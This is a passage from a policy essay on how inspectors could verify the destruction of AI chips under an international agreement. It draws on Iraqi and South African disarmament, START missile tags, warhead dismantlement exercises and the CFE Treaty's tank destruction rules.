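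Iraq, by contrast, destroyed weapons but could not prove it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and surrender them for destruction under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. That summer, apparently to conceal how much it had had, it secretly destroyed much of the rest with no inspectors present and kept poor records. It admitted to part of this in 1992 and to its biological weapons only in 1995.

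UN inspectors spent years trying to establish what weapons Iraq had held and destroyed. They had the most success with missiles. Iraq had bought 819 Scuds from the Soviet Union, so the inspectors had a starting number that did not depend on Iraq's word, and they could dig up and count engines and other wreckage. By 1997 they had accounted for all but two. Anthrax was far harder to verify. Iraq claimed to have made about 8,500 litres and poured away what was left, but no foreign supplier could confirm the amount produced, and the dumping left nothing to count. In March 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that even if new tests could measure how much anthrax was in the soil at the dump site, the results would be open to interpretation.

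Two weeks later the United States and its allies invaded, citing the missing weapons as a reason. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

South Africa also destroyed its weapons before inspectors came, but with a much better result. It dismantled the six nuclear devices it had built in 1990 and 1991, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It did not publicly reveal that the devices had existed until March 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency then had to work out whether six was the true number.

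The devices were gone, but South Africa had kept their highly enriched uranium and years of operating records from the plant that produced it. Inspectors used the records to calculate how much uranium the plant could have made, and compared this with the amount South Africa presented. At first the figures did not balance. After reviewing more records and interviewing staff, the inspectors concluded that the amount presented was consistent with what the plant had produced.

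Like Iraq's imported Scuds, chips from a foreign supplier can be checked against records the buyer cannot alter, in this case Nvidia's and TSMC's production records. Huawei's chips are closer to Iraq's domestically produced anthrax, because the main production records belong to companies controlled by the state making the declaration. South Africa also kept its own records, but inspectors could check them against its uranium. Shredded chips leave much less to measure, so inspectors who arrived after the destruction would depend almost entirely on the records.

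### Records and witnesses

The best records for this purpose date from before negotiations began, when the people keeping them had no reason to distort them. Each accelerator also appears in many records. The foundry records the wafer, the memory maker records the stacks it delivered, the chip designer and the server assembler each record a sale, customs officers record a border crossing, and the owner enters the chip in its accounts, where auditors and lenders may look at it. A state trying to hide 100,000 chips by falsifying records would need matching changes at several companies, some of them abroad. Comparing import figures with what Nvidia found on site revealed the missing Megaspeed chips.

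Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips through this supply chain instead of searching for secret data centers. They argue that the chain is narrow, while training methods that spread work across many sites could let several small data centers do the job of a large one. A verifier would first establish where the chips are, through declarations and physical inspections or by monitoring factories, and then use cameras or on-chip devices to keep them under watch. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, which fits the experience in Syria and in the nuclear cases that Baker describes.

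Sales records can establish how many chips a country acquired, but they are much less useful for tracing what happened to those chips later. If American companies had bought 300,000 A100s, a model from 2020, and sent them to recyclers before any agreement existed, those chips would look like hidden stock on paper. An A100 does about a third as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the gap in computing power would be only about 95,000 H100-equivalents. As long as owners scrap their oldest hardware first, such gaps will be larger in a count of chips than in a count of computing power.

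A state that destroyed modern chips without witnesses would have trouble proving it. Suppose supplier records show that it bought a million, and it shreds 300,000 on its own initiative, perhaps as a gesture of good faith. It then declares the remaining 700,000 and destroys half of those in front of inspectors. It has now destroyed 65% of its chips and has 350,000 left, but it can prove the destruction of only 35%. A cautious rival has to plan for 650,000, because it can't rule out that the first 300,000 are in a warehouse.

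The state would have done better to keep the 300,000 chips and destroy them later with inspectors present. It would have ended up with the same hardware and received full credit for the reduction. Keeping chips that have already failed also makes sense, as long as the agreement does not count their destruction as a sacrifice. An owner who stores a dead accelerator can match it to an entry in the sales records, but one who has had it shredded has only the recycler's certificate. Storage costs money, so companies would need a reason to pay for it. MIRI's ban on unsupervised destruction would give them one, but only from the day the treaty took effect.

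## Showing that the chip destroyed is the chip declared

Even if inspectors have a complete list of a state's chips, they see only a numbered object at the shredder. They still need to verify that it is a working accelerator and the one on the list.

The Supermicro smuggling case shows that a matching serial number is weak evidence of a machine's identity. US prosecutors allege that the accused filled a warehouse with thousands of fake servers to fool auditors while the real buyers were in China (Fortune, 2026). *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that before a US Commerce Department check in December 2025, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers, and repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Singh, Freifeld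 and Nellis report for Reuters that the stickers allegedly came from the real machines. Prosecutors say that surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling, but that the dummies still fooled the department's audit (Fortune, 2026). ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.

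If this account is right, the stickers were genuine, and an auditor who compared them with sales records would have found a match. Switching on a few of the servers would have exposed the fakes.

### Authenticity and custody

In its research on dismantling warheads, the UK government distinguishes device authentication from chain of custody. Device authentication confirms that the object a state presents is the item it declared. Chain of custody gives confidence that whatever comes out of the process originated from the object inspectors authenticated.

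Inspectors need to establish that a chip is genuine and keep custody of it until it is destroyed. If they don't test it, they may seal, film and escort an empty package to the shredder without a lapse and record it as a destroyed chip. Even a chip they have tested can be swapped for a dummy if they leave it unattended before destruction.

A good identifier helps with both tasks, because it lets inspectors match the chip they tested to the one that reaches the shredder. Accelerators could have several kinds of identifier, which differ mainly in how easily someone could copy them or move them to another part.

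### Ways to identify an accelerator

The simplest identifier is the printed serial number. It is easy to read, but a sticker comes off with warm air, and counterfeiters of ordinary chips routinely sand off the markings and print new ones. Inspectors also can't use a label on a circuit board to identify a chip package once someone has moved the package to another board.

Software can usually also read a serial number electronically. This is quicker than reading labels, and a false sticker does not affect the result. But a dummy with a cheap processor inside could return any number its builder chose.

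A cryptographic key is much harder to fake. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and records a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. Because the random number changes every time, a cheater can't pass the check by replaying an old signature.

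A cheat who obtained the private key could build a dummy that passed as the real chip. Scher and Thiergart call protection of this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted it could fake the location. The manufacturer is another weak point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into chips. A manufacturer working with its government could keep copies of the keys or put the same key in two chips, a concern the United States would have about Huawei's chips and China about Nvidia's.

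A dummy could also relay the inspector's question to the real chip over a hidden link and pass back a valid signature. To prevent this, inspectors could read the signature in a shielded room, on equipment they had checked themselves.

An electronic identity remains useful after the chip is destroyed. The parties can put its number on a list of destroyed chips, and if that number later appears in a declared data center, the destruction process failed. A state that secretly kept the chip would have to hide it permanently or give it a new identity.

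Physical fingerprints are measurable patterns that arise by accident during manufacturing, and they don't depend on a secret. For example, when a chip powers up, each cell in the static memory on its die settles at one or zero. Because of tiny differences between cells, most tend to settle at the same value each time. In laboratory tests of ordinary chips, typically a few percent of a chip's cells change between readings, while about half differ between two chips.

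Suppose inspectors read 1,000 cells and 5% of them change between readings. Two readings of the same chip will differ in about 50 places, and readings of two different chips in about 500. If the cells vary independently, inspectors who set the cut-off at 250 differences would almost never confuse the two cases by accident. But nobody appears to have published such figures for leading AI accelerators. The makers would also have to give inspectors a way to read the cells, and the method fails on a chip that won't power up.

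Inspectors could fingerprint a dead chip from the outside, using the texture of its package or the pattern of its solder joints under X-ray. In the closest test, on missiles, *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994) evaluated an ultrasonic scanner that recorded echoes from irregularities inside the composite material of rocket motor casings. The scanner had a very low probability of mistaking two different sources for the same one (false acceptance). But it made two readings of the same spot seem to come from different sources (false rejection) more often than the researchers wanted. The readings were very sensitive to the scanner's exact position, and nobody knew whether the pattern would stay stable over long periods. A chip's fingerprint might also change over years of heating and cooling.

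False rejections mostly hurt honest states. If a reader wrongly rejected 1% of genuine chips, a batch of 200,000 would produce 2,000 disputes even if no one cheated. False acceptance rates usually measure chance matches between ordinary samples, not how well a government laboratory could forge a particular fingerprint.

Hill and colleagues also describe how hard it is to attach an identifier securely. One experimental design used a network of diodes on a hard ceramic backing to give each tag its own radio response. Someone might have been able to move the tag to another missile undetected, so engineers tried gluing the diodes directly to the missile's surface. These tags responded less well, and their signatures still shifted with temperature.

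### Missile numbers under START

The diode tag was part of a larger American effort to develop tags for missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating START, a treaty signed in 1991 that reduced their long-range nuclear weapons. Many missiles would stay in service, so inspectors needed a way to tell a permitted missile from an extra one. Fuller (2006), who had managed part of the programme at the Department of Energy, estimates in *US START TID Development Program* that the US government spent $30 million on these tags over six years.

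Sandia National Laboratories developed a tag made of shiny mineral particles scattered at random in clear plastic. A reading device lit it from 20 angles and compared the reflections with earlier images. Another American laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, defeated the first version in about 1988 or 1989. After that, the programme normally had one laboratory develop a tag and another try to defeat it. Two designs survived, an improved Sandia tag and the ultrasonic scanner. Fuller remembers both as ready for deployment, but Hill and colleagues write that the ultrasonic system went no further than developmental testing.

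Negotiators used neither. Fuller did not know why, but thought it plausible that one or both governments found the technology too complicated or intrusive, or that the United States gave it up for political convenience. The treaty instead used numbers that each country applied to its own missiles.

According to the US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers had to be identified by a production number that never repeated, which the inspected country applied "using its own technology". If a missile already existed when the treaty was signed and was kept in a launch canister, only the canister needed a number, so an inspector who read it identified the canister, but not the missile inside. Newer missiles had to have numbers on both the canister and the first stage. The inspected country declared which canister number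 went with which first-stage number and could not change either.

Inspectors read the number before elimination began. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination*, they also made whatever observations and measurements they needed to confirm the type and quantity of missiles. If they couldn't determine the type of a missile in its canister, the host had to resolve the problem, if necessary by taking the missile out. The inspectors then watched the elimination.

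A plain number was probably good enough for START because anyone who moved it to a dummy would have had to build a convincing dummy about 20 metres long and hide the real missile. A dummy accelerator is far easier to make, and the real one fits in a drawer. Chips therefore need a stronger check, though the rule about pairs also works well for them. A record linking each chip's electronic identity to the labels on its board and server would reveal if someone had moved a package or a sticker.

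### What a short working test adds

Inspectors can learn much of what they need by running the chip. They could put it in a server they had checked, with no outside connection, and fill its high-bandwidth memory with random numbers they chose. The chip would then multiply large matrices of these numbers for a few minutes while the inspectors timed it and compared its results with known answers. An empty package or a burnt-out chip would fail, and a cheaper model with a false label would be too slow.

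The test would not show which chip of that model was in the server, but two working chips of the same model are nearly interchangeable. If a state keeps a declared chip and presents an undeclared working one of the same model in its place, it still loses a working chip, and the parties will have recorded the one it kept as destroyed. The state gains from the swap only if the chip it presents is worth less than the one it keeps.

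A working test is most valuable right next to the shredder. If inspectors test a chip there and then watch it go in, they need to maintain custody over only a few meters. Testing in the data center is more convenient because the power and cooling are already there, but inspectors must then make sure no chips are swapped on the way to the shredder.

Testing chips at the shredder is slower but may be manageable. If each test took ten minutes and 100 test positions ran around the clock, inspectors could test 200,000 chips in about two weeks. Testing a random sample would take much less time, and the sample size would depend on how much cheating the parties are willing to risk.

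### From the rack to the shredder

Even with a test at the end, inspectors have good reason to follow the chips from the data center. The declaration describes chips in particular racks, and a break along the way tells inspectors where to look for missing ones. A workable custody procedure might look like this:

| Step | Evidence | Swap it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the rack | Film of the removal; a record of each chip's server and slot | The host substitutes old boards from a storeroom |
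| Reading and testing | Serial numbers, a signature from the chip's key, test results | A dummy or dead chip takes the place of a working one |
| Sealing the container | A list of the contents; close-up photographs of the seal | The host changes the contents after the test |
| Transport | An intact seal, an escort's log, a record of the route | Someone replaces chips, or the whole container, on the road |
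| Storage | Camera recordings, seals on the doors, a log of every entry | Someone replaces chips overnight |
| Opening at the shredder | Comparison of the seal with the photographs; new readings and tests | A swap that got past the earlier checks |

The measure in the last row is a backup for all the others. In the earlier example, a state swapped 150,000 of its 200,000 chips on the way to the shredder. If inspectors test ten randomly chosen chips on arrival, the chance that all ten work is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Small swaps are much harder to catch this way, so the seals matter more for those.

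Each container needs one seal, so 200,000 chips packed 1,000 to a container need 200 seals, plus whatever the storage building requires. A sealed crate should be enough for a journey of a few days. Securing servers left unattended for months is harder, and Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures among the work still to be done.

### What went wrong in the warhead exercises

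No country has followed AI chips through such a procedure under a treaty, but several have rehearsed a similar one with imitation warheads. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an exercise held in Norway in June 2009. The countries switched roles to reduce the risk of spreading nuclear secrets. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling an "Odin" bomb, and Britain supplied the inspectors from "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

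The dismantlement took several days. At each agreed stage, the hosts presented the radioactive component in a different sealed container, and every night they locked it in a secured store. The plan included cameras, but the exercise only simulated them. The hosts provided the seals, so the inspectors added glitter in an adhesive to make each one unique. They photographed the glitter patterns and later switched between old and new images to look for changes.

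This comparison worked very well, but the seals were less dependable. Some began to peel off the painted walls. Others were in places where inspectors struggled to photograph the glitter, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. At times they outnumbered the host staff, which gave some inspectors a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

Despite these problems, custody was good enough that the inspectors were highly confident the objects Torland had declared went through the whole process. However, they could not confirm that the bomb was an Odin, a difficulty that Norway and the United Kingdom call the "initialization problem". The radiation measurements were consistent with the declaration, and the hosts supplied documents with matching serial numbers, but neither proved what the object was. The UK government also warned in its presentation on the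 exercise that custody depends on measurements as well as seals.

Germany and France organised two more exercises, called NuDiVe, as part of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. The first took place at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in September 2019, with participants from 11 countries. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020), written partly by organisers of the exercise, concluded that states with and without nuclear weapons can verify disarmament together.

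The second exercise, in April 2022, took place in the same building with more equipment, but at the end the inspectors could not confirm the dismantlement. The French and German foreign ministries' *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes adhesive seals for doors, equipment and containers, five cameras that filmed one another, and an electronic seal that sent laser light around a fibre-optic loop and recorded whenever someone opened it. The inspectors were supposed to have the hosts put the electronic seal on the container of nuclear material right after the dismantlement, before anyone moved the container.

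Instead, the hosts suggested sealing it in the equipment room, because they mistakenly thought they needed a camera terminal there. The inspectors there agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had checked that room for radioactive sources or hidden exits, and only one inspector was present when the seal went on. One of the two cameras covering the room failed for a few minutes. Then the seal's terminal malfunctioned, and technicians brought in a replacement that nobody had declared authentic.

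Afterwards the inspectors could not rule out that a host leaning over the open container had removed something, or that someone had attached material to the container's cart. The hosts admitted the mistake but were confident that nothing had gone missing. So the hosts failed the inspection even though they were apparently complying with the treaty.

Independent evaluators found that many participants did not know the procedures well enough, partly because the pandemic had prevented them from preparing together. The evaluators wanted at least two inspectors on every task and thought working cameras could have saved the inspectors' confidence. Participants in a separate US–UK exercise in 2010 and 2011 also found that confidence was easily disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

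These were rehearsals with one imitation weapon at a time, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for a large programme. But the problems were mostly ordinary, such as paint that didn't hold a seal and people who misunderstood the next step. A chip programme with hundreds of containers would probably have incidents like these regularly, even if nobody cheated.

A chip destruction regime would also have a better way to recover from handling failures. The French and German foreign ministries note that repetition can hardly correct a failure that occurs while moving or sealing the container. If a seal came off a crate of accelerators, inspectors could test the chips again, provided the parties had agreed on this remedy in advance. If two containers of 1,000 chips each lost their seals, inspectors might have to run 2,000 more tests.

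### Do chips need an information barrier?

An information barrier is a device that takes a measurement and shows only whether the object passed. Britain and Norway built two prototypes from a joint design. Each had a radiation detector and an electronic unit that checked whether the gamma rays from a sealed container matched the type of material the host had declared. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit immediately deleted its data afterward.

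Warhead inspectors need such a device because detailed measurements could reveal how to build a bomb, which would threaten the host's security and breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But each side then has to trust a box whose data nobody may see. Britain and Norway used simple, replaceable modules so that inspectors could take some away to examine, but the data processing module might have to stay with the host after a measurement. The exercise did not test whether inspectors could authenticate equipment that hosts supplied.

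Most accelerators would not need an information barrier. Nvidia sells its chips commercially, so a rival government can probably get one and measure it however it likes. Testing whether a particular B300 multiplies numbers at the normal speed would reveal very little more. An unplugged accelerator also no longer holds its owner's data.

Commercial chips also make the initialization problem much easier. Inspectors can compare a chip with a genuine example bought elsewhere. Because the chips are going to be destroyed anyway, inspectors can also cut some open and look at the dies, which no nuclear power would let foreign inspectors do to a warhead.

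The exceptions are chips that a company or a government keeps to itself. A state might not want to reveal how fast its newest military processor is, or how closely a company's custom design resembles a competitor's. A jointly built test server could show a green light when a chip exceeded an agreed speed, without revealing the exact result. The inspectors could not cut samples open, and they would find it harder to obtain a genuine chip for comparison.

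Serial numbers may be more sensitive than performance data, because the numbers on smuggled chips could expose the sellers. An information barrier could check each number against a sealed list and show only whether the chip was listed and had not already been destroyed. But if the United States never saw the numbers, it couldn't compare them with Nvidia's sales records.

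## When equipment counts as destroyed: the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty

Once inspectors have tracked the right object to the right building, they still need to know when it counts as destroyed. An army workshop could repair a tank with a burst gun barrel by replacing the barrel. Melting the tank down would rule out repair, but melting tens of thousands of tanks would be slow and expensive. The negotiators of the CFE Treaty chose a standard between these two and specified, part by part, how much damage was enough.

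### A general test and a list of cuts

The treaty uses "reduction" to mean removing a weapon from a state's count, which in most cases meant destroying it. The rules are in a separate document, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, available from the Federation of American Scientists. Its general rule is that parties must reduce equipment in a way that prevents its "further use or restoration for military purposes".

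Under that test alone, an inspector and the host could disagree about whether a skilled welder could rebuild a tank, and neither could prove their view without trying. So the protocol also lists specific procedures for each type of weapon, and any procedure on the list is "deemed sufficient". Once a crew has made the listed cuts, the tank no longer counts, even if someone suspects that a workshop could still make some use of it. The host gets no credit for a method it devises itself.

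According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, the general test matters most when there is doubt about whether a state has followed the detailed procedures. States could choose their own tools, such as plastic explosive or TNT, as long as the damage met the standard. They could also propose new procedures, which needed approval from the Joint Consultative Group, the body in which the parties met to run the treaty. States with a great deal to destroy had asked for this option because they feared that the listed methods would be burdensome.

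### How to destroy a tank

A state had to bring each tank to a declared reduction site with at least its hull, turret and main gun. The gun included the tube, the breech (the closed rear end, where the crew loads the shell) and the trunnions (the pivots on which the gun tilts up and down), along with their mounts. The state could remove and keep every other part, including the engine and radios.

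The listed parts had to arrive as a "complete assembly", joined together as one tank. According to the American commentary, negotiators wanted to stop states from collecting pieces of derelict tanks and presenting them as a real tank that they had already taken apart.

A tank that had not run for years would still qualify under the rule if it had its hull, turret and gun. This did little harm, because the treaty set ceilings and did not require equal losses.

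Most crews used the first of the four listed methods, severing. After removing the turret and the special equipment that operated the weapons, they had to:

1. weld the breech block to the breech ring in at least two places, or cut through one side of the ring;
2. cut the gun tube in two, no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring;
3. cut off one of the trunnions and its mount in the turret;
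4. cut two sections out of the rim of the hole in the hull where the turret sits, each covering at least 60 degrees of the circle and reaching at least 200 millimetres outward;
5. cut away the parts of both hull sides that contain the openings for the final drives, the gears that turn the tracks.

In the second method, a crew placed explosive charges in the gun tube, inside the turret and on the inner and outer faces of the hull's side, then detonated them all at once. The explosion had to crack and distort the hull and turret, split the gun tube, wreck the gun's mount and destroy at least one road wheel attachment point.

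Instead of cutting the hull, a state could crush the hull and turret until each was at least 20% narrower, though it still had to disable the gun by welding and cutting. The last option was to drop a heavy steel wrecking ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in at least three places and the turret in one. The ball also had to disable a trunnion, visibly deform the breech ring, and crack or bend the gun tube.

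### Why these parts

According to the American commentary, the procedures aim to remove a tank's firepower, mobility and armour protection. The cuts to the gun remove its firepower, and the cuts around the final drives remove its mobility. Cutting into the hull damages the armour, and a hull with a broken turret ring can't easily carry another turret.

Damaging one part of a weapon was not enough if the owner had spares. The commentary explains that some artillery has replaceable tubes, so a state that destroyed only the tube could mount a new one on the old breech. The artillery procedures therefore covered both the tube and the breech. Turrets were on the list partly to stop states from keeping them and building new tanks around them.

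The treaty also specified where to cut. A crew severing a combat aircraft had to divide the fuselage into three parts away from the factory assembly joints, because mechanics might have rejoined sections that were separated at those joints.

Aircraft could arrive without wings because several states insisted on salvaging the wings. The procedures were generally meant to leave something an inspector could judge with simple equipment. For example, a tape measure is enough to check that a cut is within 100 millimetres of a breech ring. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors could bring cameras, binoculars, flashlights, compasses, laptops and tape measures, but they needed the host's approval for anything more sophisticated.

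### The exceptions and their caps

Each party could also reduce a limited amount of equipment in ways that spared more of it. For tanks, the limits were these:

| Exception | Cap | What the cap guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to a civilian vehicle | 5.7%, up to 750 tanks, or 150 if that is greater | The vehicle can still drive, so an army might take it back |
| Destruction by accident | 1.5% | No inspector sees the loss, so a state might invent it |
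| Static display | 1% or 8 tanks, whichever is greater | The hull, turret and gun stay largely whole |
| Use as a ground target | 2.5% | The gun tube and the turret ring stay uncut |

The commentary gives reasons for only some of these caps. The others follow fairly clearly from how much of the tank survives.

Conversion had the largest allowance, and the Soviet Union was its main supporter. Only listed types of vehicle could be converted, and only for 14 civilian purposes, including bulldozers, fire engines, cranes and mineral crushers. A crew first had to disable the gun and cut away the top armour from the front of the hull to the middle of the turret opening. The tank stopped counting at that point, before the conversion was finished, because the Soviet Union wanted help meeting the deadline. To keep track of unfinished vehicles, the treaty required the owner to report them until the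 work was done and to destroy any it decided not to convert.

If equipment was destroyed in an accident, the state had to notify the others within seven days and send documentary evidence within 90. It did not have to provide photographs, since many aircraft are lost at sea. A similar rule let each party shoot down up to 200 of its own combat aircraft as target drones. According to the commentary, the parties limited the number because they could not agree on a right to inspect this method of destruction.

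Before putting a tank on static display, a party had to remove its engine and transmission and damage the mounts, or fill the engine compartment with concrete or resin. It also had to make the fuel tank unable to hold fuel and weld the gun so that it could not turn or tilt. Parties could keep two working examples of every type for museums.

The percentages apply to the maximum number of tanks a party was allowed to keep, not the number it had to get rid of. A party with a ceiling of 4,000 tanks could convert 228, lose 60 to accidents, display 40 and use 100 as targets, for a total of 428. These exceptions would cover less than a tenth of the required reduction if the party had to get rid of 5,000 tanks, but more than four-fifths if it had to get rid of only 500.

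### Inspecting the wreckage

A state had to announce each round of reductions, which lasted 30 to 90 days, at least 15 days ahead. The notice listed the site, the types of equipment, the estimated number, the units it came from and the planned procedures. Any other party could then send up to nine inspectors on 96 hours' notice. The host could not refuse these inspections, and they did not count against its inspection quota, but it did not have to receive more than one team at a site at a time.

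The host country wanted inspectors to see the tanks at a reduction site, whereas it might have had something to hide at an ordinary military base. Inspectors gave only 36 hours' notice before visiting ordinary bases, but quotas limited their visits.

Inspectors could record factory serial numbers before the work began or put their own marks on the equipment. The host kept a register of every item's serial number and the dates when work on it started and finished. It also had to keep the cut parts available for at least three days after the round ended, unless inspectors finished with them sooner.

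The inspectors had the right to stay for the whole round but rarely did. A history of the inspections, published by the Federation of American Scientists, calls staying throughout an impractical and unnecessary expense. A team would usually arrive at the start, record or mark the equipment, perhaps watch a crew destroy one or two items, and go home. At the end, the same team or another came to match the numbers on the wreckage and check the cuts.

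This left the tanks with the host for weeks, without the seals and cameras that took up so much time in the warhead exercises. The procedure was still reasonable, because the large pieces of a cut-up tank are good evidence that it was destroyed. To keep a marked tank and cut up another, the host would have had to forge the mark or serial number on the substitute.

The parties also counted what each state held before and after the reductions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* describes two 120-day inspection periods, one at the start to check the declarations and one at the end to check what was left. In each, a party had to accept inspections of up to 20% of its declared units and sites. During the three years in between, the quota fell to 10% a year because inspectors also had unlimited access to the reductions.

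The system could have been more intrusive. Houser (1990) wrote *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* for the US Department of Energy a few months before the treaty was signed, and assumed that both alliances wanted the lightest verification they could get and would not accept a long-term foreign presence. Houser expected tags and other technology to be needed mainly in a follow-on treaty with cuts on both sides, when inspectors would have to track smaller numbers of weapons.

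### What the parties destroyed, and what it cost

The treaty took effect in July 1992 and gave the parties 40 months, until 16 November 1995, to complete their reductions. By then they had reduced 18,295 tanks, 17,435 armoured vehicles, 9,349 pieces of artillery, 2,096 planes and 249 helicopters. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) gives the total as 47,424, or 95% of what was required, which implies that they were about 2,500 items short. Reductions continued after the deadline, and *When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay) reports a later total of 58,000.

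Inspectors made 2,351 visits of all kinds in those 40 months. Wallner found that, apart from isolated cases, the visits revealed no serious difficulties or signs of violations. Fighting in the Caucasus made some areas too unsafe to inspect, however. Nobody could establish what Armenia and Azerbaijan had gained or lost in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

Money caused much of the delay. By the end of March 1995, NATO countries had completed 90% of their reductions, and the eastern group only 70%. Belarus had stopped in February, citing economic difficulties. It wanted to sell its surplus tanks instead of paying to cut them up, and hoped for Western aid. It resumed in October, after Germany promised support and the first technical help arrived, but this was too late to finish on time. The Federation of American Scientists lists 548 tanks, 446 armoured vehicles and 88 aircraft that Belarus still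 had to reduce. Azerbaijan was over its limit by 615 armoured vehicles and 58 artillery pieces, and Armenia by 65 armoured vehicles.

Germany had the second-largest obligation, after Russia's, because it had inherited the East German army's equipment at reunification. It finished early, in May 1995, at an estimated cost of more than 100 million Deutschmarks. But it met a substantial part of its obligation by selling weapons or giving them to NATO allies.

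An ally that received German tanks still had to stay under its own ceiling, so these transfers did not let NATO keep more tanks overall, though it could end up with better ones if the ally scrapped older tanks to make room. Exports outside Europe had no such limit. Several Central and Eastern European countries exported surplus weapons, which the treaty allowed but Wallner calls morally questionable.

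Some states lowered their declared numbers without destroying equipment. Equipment awaiting export did not count toward the treaty's limits, so several countries put that label on some of theirs. Russia declared several hundred items as awaiting removal from the treaty area, a category that did not exist in the treaty. The destruction rules worked well when states applied them, and the disputes were mostly about equipment that never went through the destruction process.

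### The weapons east of the Urals

The largest dispute began before the treaty was signed. The treaty covered only the territory between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. In 1990, during the talks, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles to bases east of the Urals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. This was legal because there was no treaty yet.

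The Soviet Union moved the equipment partly because it had announced unilateral cuts and had agreed with Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany to withdraw its forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, a US Senate document, also attributes the move to a wish in the Soviet defence establishment to escape the treaty's destruction requirements. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 items, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the transfers had cut the expected total by about half.

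The declaration that Moscow submitted at signature assigned 6,289 items to naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and rocket forces. The other parties considered this a serious breach, and many of them, including the United States, suspended ratification. There was also an argument about whose numbers to use. In a speech reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a critic told the US Senate that officials wanted to calculate the Soviet obligation from the Soviet Union's own declaration, which gave a figure of 19,670 items. The critic maintained that US intelligence had shown the data to be grossly inaccurate.

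In June 1991 the Soviet Union offered a compromise, pledging to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995. The pledge was a political commitment outside the treaty and gave other states no right to inspect the work. Moscow promised only to provide enough visible evidence of it. The offer allowed ratification to go ahead.

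Russia inherited the pledge and fell far behind. Shortly before the deadline, General Dmitry Kharchenko said Russia did not have the money to meet it and asked for three more years. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he reported that Russia had destroyed 1,141 tanks, 608 armoured vehicles and 2,709 artillery pieces, about 31% of the promised 14,500. He said the rest posed no threat, because weather and lack of maintenance had made it useless.

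In May 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000 and partly accepted his view of the weather. Russia could leave tanks and armoured vehicles outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open, and a group of foreign experts could look at them, at their own expense, before Russia scrapped them. Wallner describes this as accepting simple decay as a method of reduction. The new pledge also referred to "the availability of financial resources". *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (Overheid.nl, 1997) records the parties' understanding that this phrase did not affect other arms control obligations.

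So Russia largely met its obligations west of the Urals but fulfilled less than a third of its pledge to the east, in the same years and with the same types of weapons. Inspections may explain part of the difference, but the western obligations were also legally binding, and tanks in Siberia worried NATO much less than tanks near its borders. Russia may have spent its limited money where failure would have worse consequences.

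### A similar rule for accelerators

The annex on destroying chips that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unwritten could take much of its structure from the CFE protocol.

A similar rule for AI accelerators would start by naming the parts that must be destroyed. These are the dies and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are joined in one package. The owner could keep the boards, coolers, host processors and racks, as armies kept tank engines. Memory belongs on the list for much the same reason that gun breeches did. Huawei is reported to have more dies than it has memory for, so if a workshop could recover working memory from "destroyed" packages, that memory might be used to complete other accelerators.

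Each chip would have to arrive as a complete assembly, with all the dies and memory stacks specified for its model still attached to the common base. If both sides are supposed to make the same sacrifice, checking only for completeness, as under the CFE Treaty, would not be enough. A burnt-out package still has all its parts, just as an inoperable tank still has its hull, turret and gun, so inspectors would also need to run the chip.

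The annex would then set a result that inspectors can see and measure. This could be a maximum fragment size, checked by passing the debris through a sieve, or a minimum number of cuts through every die and memory stack. The damage must go through the silicon and not just the solder between the package and the board, because a workshop can remake a solder joint. Engineers would need to determine how small the pieces must be, but the annex should specify a number so that an inspector and a host don't have to debate what a laboratory might one day repair. Because repair methods may improve, the treaty's technical body would need the power to remove a destruction method from the list for future use. The CFE reduction protocol has a procedure for adding methods but none for removing them.

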